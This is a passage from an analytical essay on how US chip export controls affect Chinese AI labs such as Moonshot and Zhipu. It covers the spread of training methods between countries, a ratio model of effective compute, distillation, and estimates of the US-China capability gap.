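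Moonshot seems to be the most exposed. It normally releases a major model every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that chips in China couldn't make up the difference. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information.

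Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but a source told Reuters that the rule could delay the model to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The source also blamed part of the existing delay on US companies' defences against distillation.

These forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and companies that hope for looser rules have a reason to emphasise the damage. Still, the forecasts are evidence against the idea that a chip shortage leads to efficiency gains that make up for it. If Moonshot could quickly replace chips with more efficient methods, losing its overseas chips wouldn't double the time between its models. If each new model takes a fixed amount of compute, a doubling implies that Moonshot gets roughly half its compute abroad. That would mean it developed K3's efficient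 design while it still had access to some of the best chips in the world.

Zhipu's stopgap release, GLM-5.4, shows why it will be hard to credit the rule with new methods. The model has 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. The design looks like a way to stretch limited compute, but Zhipu released the model only four days after the rule took effect, so it must have developed the design earlier.

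Adaptation over several years could look quite different. Moonshot is trying to rent more compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei-based systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with US models to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable later. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds little evidence, current or historical, that controls preserve a technological lead for long.

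In Hanlon's cotton study, the relative price of Indian cotton recovered as the technology for using it improved, because mills could do more with it. The equivalent evidence here would be training software that makes Huawei's chips worth more to Chinese labs than expected from their specifications. Such software would be induced innovation in the strict sense, and it would help US labs very little, since they don't use those chips.

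The rule affects Moonshot and Alibaba more than DeepSeek because they rely more on overseas data centres. If scarcity drives efficiency, they should publish noticeably more compute-saving work than DeepSeek over the next two years. But US labs have tightened their defences against distillation at the same time, and a person familiar with Moonshot says those defences have also slowed the company. Chan expects the defences to affect post-training first and the loss of overseas compute to affect large pre-training runs, so the timing of any slowdown may help distinguish their effects.

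## Whether US labs use the methods, and what happens to the gap

Even if the chip shortage pushed Chinese labs to find methods they would otherwise have missed, those methods would help China catch up only if US labs didn't use them too. Most Chinese labs publish their methods, and a lab with eight times as many chips frees eight times as much compute by using the same method.

### Eight units against one

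A lab's effective compute is the amount of compute it has multiplied by how efficiently it uses it. Suppose US labs have 8 units of compute and Chinese labs have 1, which is close to the ratio of the national totals. If both have an efficiency of 1, the ratio of their effective compute is also 8. If Chinese labs then quadruple their efficiency and keep the method secret, the ratio falls to 2. Once US labs adopt the method, they have 32 units of effective compute against 4, and the ratio returns to 8.

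The ratio can be converted into time. US compute has grown about 2.8-fold a year, and if training methods improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows a little more than 8-fold. At exactly 8-fold a year, it doubles every four months, so the lag in months is

$$4 \times \log_2 \frac{k_{US}\, C_{US}}{k_{CN}\, C_{CN}}$$

where $C$ is each side's compute and $k$ its efficiency.

| Who has the fourfold gain | US effective compute | Chinese effective compute | Ratio | Lag |
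|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 1 | 8 | 12 months |
| Chinese labs only | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 months |
| Both | 32 | 4 | 8 | 12 months |
| Both, but US labs get only a twofold gain from it | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 months |
| Both, and US labs also have a secret twofold gain | 64 | 4 | 16 | 16 months |

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) made this argument about falling training costs in general. It distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets each developer reach a higher level on the same budget. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Many more companies could then afford such a model, but OpenAI reportedly went on to spend up to $100 million on GPT-4.

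In the simplest version of their model, every developer gets each improvement at the same time, but in practice copying takes time. If methods improve 3-fold a year and Chinese labs always have each improvement four months before US labs, the Chinese labs keep an advantage of $3^{1/3}$, or about 1.4-fold. That would cut the lag in the example from 12 months to 10.

The delay can also favour the United States, because US labs can read about Chinese methods in papers, while secret US methods spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and researchers who change jobs. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that the leading developers had largely stopped publishing. For example, OpenAI described how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4.

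The ratio returns to 8 only if US labs copy the methods quickly, the methods work as well with 8 units of compute as with 1, extra effective compute keeps improving models, and Chinese labs have no lasting know-how that others can't copy.

### What US developers visibly use

Developers that publish their research copy each other's methods within months. A team led by Meta recommended CISPO four months after MiniMax released it, and Nvidia adopted on-policy distillation two months after Xiaomi described using it to merge several teacher models.

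*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small US reasoning model that combines several of the methods. The model, from the San Francisco company Zyphra, activates 0.76 billion of its 8.4 billion parameters for each token. Zyphra trained it with Muon, including the rescaling that Moonshot had added. For RL, it used asynchronous rollouts and the token averaging from Dr. GRPO, a revision of DeepSeek's algorithm. Zyphra's method for spreading work evenly over the experts also builds on DeepSeek's. Zyphra designed its own compressed attention, which shrinks the KV cache to an eighth of its usual size.

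ZAYA1-8B matches or beats DeepSeek's R1-0528, a far larger model from May 2025, on several mathematics and programming benchmarks. Zyphra pre-trained and fine-tuned ZAYA1-8B on AMD chips, so at least Muon does not depend on Nvidia's hardware. But the model is very small compared with frontier models, and Washbourne and colleagues changed too many things at once to determine how much each Chinese method contributed.

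Standard training software spreads the methods further, because a US developer can try a method such as Muon by changing a few settings.

Some US companies build directly on Chinese models. A company that starts from a finished base model can do only the RL itself, which also saves it the compute for pre-training. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on a Chinese model. Cursor confirmed in March 2026 that its coding model Composer 2 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

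Jin and colleagues measured the spread of Chinese models in the United States. US and Chinese developers adopted open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek at similar rates just after release, although US growth levelled off sooner. Researchers at US companies cite Chinese models in their papers, with only a modest preference for American ones. US patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and compliance rules discourage companies from naming Chinese models. If so, patents understate their use. Citations in papers may overstate it, since researchers may have tested a model only for comparison.

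### What the closed labs have said

Outsiders can't check the training methods of the US companies with the most chips. Someone who can only query GPT-6 or Claude can't tell whether the developer used a critic in training, or which update rule and optimizer it chose.

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had used to develop o1. If so, OpenAI didn't need R1 to learn how to train reasoning models. Chen did not list the ideas, so his remark doesn't show whether OpenAI had also dropped the critic. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to play down a rival's originality.

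Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay the same month called "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". Amodei guessed that better methods were making training about four times cheaper each year, and argued that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly in line with this trend. Amodei thought V3 came close to US models seven to ten months older. At a fourfold improvement a year, ordinary progress over that time would cut the cost by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. The difference this time, Amodei wrote, was that the first company to demonstrate the expected saving was Chinese. Amodei also argued that companies respond to cheaper training by spending more on it, because a smarter model is worth so much (the performance effect).

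Anthropic supports export controls, and Amodei wrote the essay to defend them. His arithmetic still makes sense, but it depends on a guess about the speed of progress that only people inside the labs can check.

The closed labs' incentives are easier to judge than their methods. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training rises from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. At 55%, a method that halves the compute needed for post-training frees 27.5% of a lab's total compute. For a US lab with 16 times as much compute as a Chinese rival, that is 4.4 times the rival's entire supply. It would be very surprising if these companies ignored a published method that worked.

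### Scale and the returns to compute

A method may work better or worse for a lab with 8 units of compute than for a lab with 1. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Methods like this favour the lab with more chips. If a method doubles the efficiency of Chinese labs with 1 unit of compute and quadruples that of US labs with 8, publishing it raises the ratio of US to Chinese effective compute from 8 to 16.

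Muon, by contrast, may help labs with less compute more. On the curves that Moonshot fitted, its advantage shrinks slightly as compute grows. If US labs had eight times as much compute as Chinese labs, Muon would be about 8% less useful to them, and the ratio of effective compute would be 7.4 instead of 8. US adoption would therefore still cancel almost all of the advantage that Chinese labs get from Muon.

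US labs have little use for methods that get more out of particular chips, such as DeepSeek's ways of working around the H800's slow links. These methods give Chinese labs a lasting gain, but it mostly makes up for the handicap that the export controls imposed.

Even if the ratio stays constant, the gap between what the models can do may change. On the RL curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, in the simple case where $B = 1$, a lab with effective compute $E$ gets a share $E/(E + C_{\text{mid}})$ of the possible gain. The table shows what happens when both sides adopt a fourfold improvement and the ratio stays at 8.

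| Compute needed for half the possible gain | Chinese and US labs before | Difference | Chinese and US labs after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (labs near the ceiling) | 50% and 89% | 39 points | 80% and 97% | 17 points |
| 32 units (labs far from the ceiling) | 3% and 20% | 17 points | 11% and 50% | 39 points |

An improvement that both leader and follower use helps the follower catch up when performance is near a ceiling, but widens the gap when it is further away. Pilz and colleagues illustrate the first case with handwritten digit recognition, where programs have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s and more compute hardly helps anyone. But developers keep moving to harder tasks, so a ceiling on one test is weak evidence about the ceiling on the next.

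### Faster pre-training at OpenAI

Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that returns to work on pre-training are not flattening. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity, or pre-training loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token, here in a held-out part of OpenAI's own code. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. At 0.91, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%, and at 0.76 about 47%.

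*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. On Moonshot's AdamW curve, doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.7%, so a fall of 0.156 from a starting point near 0.9 would take about five doublings in a year, or a 32-fold rise in effective compute. This estimate is rough, because Moonshot's test models were thousands of times smaller and trained on other data, but it is far above the 8-fold growth assumed in the ratio model.

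Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI doing the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, offers a similar explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then within a few months solved the problem, applied its accumulated research and used chips it already had. If that is right, part of the speed-up came from clearing a backlog and won't continue.

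The shape of the curve may also be partly an artefact. The researcher Toby Ord worries about this, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The post also mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. It notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In that period, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training, where most of the Chinese methods apply.

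On 4 December 2026 Anthropic followed with its own curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure does not depend on RL, so it can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI has adopted any Chinese RL method. Neither company has said whether Muon contributed to its gains in pre-training. The data show that OpenAI had a large source of progress of its own in 2026. If Chinese labs did not match it, the gap would have widened even if US labs had adopted every Chinese method.

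### What a follower gains

The ratio model leaves out a second flow of help, from the leader to the follower. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares it to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. A lab a few months behind can distill the leader's models, buy training data and RL environments for perhaps a tenth of what the leader paid, and skip ideas that the leader has already shown to fail.

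The Institute for Progress estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put US models about 13 months ahead. The Institute estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead, or half. Because 16 is 4 times 4, half of the lead corresponds to a fourfold gain in effective compute. Distillation alone would therefore account for the low end of the four-to-seven-fold efficiency advantage that Azhar and Petrovic estimated.

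This estimate leaves almost nothing for better Chinese algorithms to explain, since subtracting 6.5 months from an expected lag of 13 gives a figure close to the seven months that Epoch AI observes. But the evidence for it is scarce and comes partly from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1. If distillation were worth only three months, something else would have to explain the other three, and a 1.9-fold efficiency advantage would be enough.

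The balance may soon become clearer, because US labs now hide their models' full reasoning and screen for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk says a coding agent's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese lab can copy those actions, test the resulting code and run its own RL on top.

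The United States seems to have the advantage in lasting know-how. Qian cites research that found 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as US labs, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. ChinaTalk acknowledges that China has produced some outstanding innovations, especially in efficiency, but argues that these spread to US labs and that US innovations far outnumber them. US labs keep their innovations secret, so outsiders can't count them.

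### How large the gap is

Most 2026 estimates put Chinese models three to nine months behind US ones. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has its own tests. Other comparisons use scores instead of months. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports on a joint British and American study, and *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) covers a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis. Tom's Hardware gives the November standings from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

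| Date | What they compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2026 | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and leading US models, at hacking | 32.2% against an average of 76.2% | Shen |
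| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model, on LiveBench | 81.1 against 83.4 | The Business Times |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, on the Intelligence Index | 47 against 65 | Tom's Hardware |

The last two rows seem to contradict each other. Bloomberg Intelligence concluded in October that the US lead had shrunk from 15% earlier in the year to a record low of 3%. A few weeks later, K3.1 Pro was 28% behind Claude Fable 5.2. In between, US labs had released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for made-up facts. LiveBench scores above 80 also leave little room for a better model to stand out, as with the ceiling in the RL example. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

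Measuring the gap in months has problems too. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores jump from one release to the next, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier US model's score exactly. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in June, and US models scored 148 the previous November and 153 in February. The gap is seven months if measured from the weaker US model and four if measured from the stronger one. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

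Release dates may also make the gap look too small. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch AI's figure, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Public benchmarks probably understate the gap too, since private tests have shown a longer lag.

Comparing open and closed models is different from comparing Chinese and US models, because US and European companies release open-weight models too. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate was that open models were four months behind closed ones, up from three in an earlier version. The gap also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on its test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

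Bloomberg Intelligence's figures show China's gap to the frontier falling from 15% to 9% and then 3%, but they cover less than a year and the other measures don't show the same trend. CAISI found in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model but still trailed the leading US ones, and five months later it found the same of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. The ratio model predicts a roughly stable lag if US labs absorb Chinese methods. But the lag could also be stable because Chinese labs' gains from better methods and distillation roughly offset the faster growth in US compute.

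### Cheap and good enough

Some analysts think the frontier gap is the wrong thing to measure, because most customers don't need the best model. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 handle about 75% of the engineering tasks the company tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of US models. US models are still better at the most complex tasks.

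If all tasks cost the same on a given model, a company that sends three quarters of them to a Chinese model would pay 40% of what it would pay to use only US models. A company that can't tell in advance which tasks are hard could try the Chinese model on everything and redo the failures on a US model, which would cost 45%. These figures leave out the work of checking the results, and Larridin's 75% comes from its own customers. In a McKinsey survey, 20% of business leaders said AI expenses limit how much they use it.

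A model's price depends on more than its efficiency. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence expects that China's AI industry could stay unprofitable until 2030 because of a price war among more than 1,100 language models. Investors may therefore be subsidizing some of the low prices of Chinese models. US developers are also competing for the same customers. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the Intelligence Index, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which came out months earlier.

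The market view and the frontier view can both be right, because they concern different uses. For sorting emails or writing routine code, a model above a certain level is good enough, and the access effect makes such models available to everyone. Pilz and colleagues note that a small lead is worth far more where models compete directly, as in financial trading. Cybersecurity is similar, and Kimi K3 scored less than half as well as the leading US models in that area.

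If the aim of the chip controls is to keep US models ahead, adoption by US labs protects that lead even when Chinese methods improve. If the aim is to stop China from ever building a model with a particular dangerous ability, efficiency gains work against the controls whoever adopts them, because each gain lowers the compute that the ability requires. At a constant ratio of 8, the controls would delay that model by only about a year. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers use such a delay for defence, for example by having their stronger models find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.
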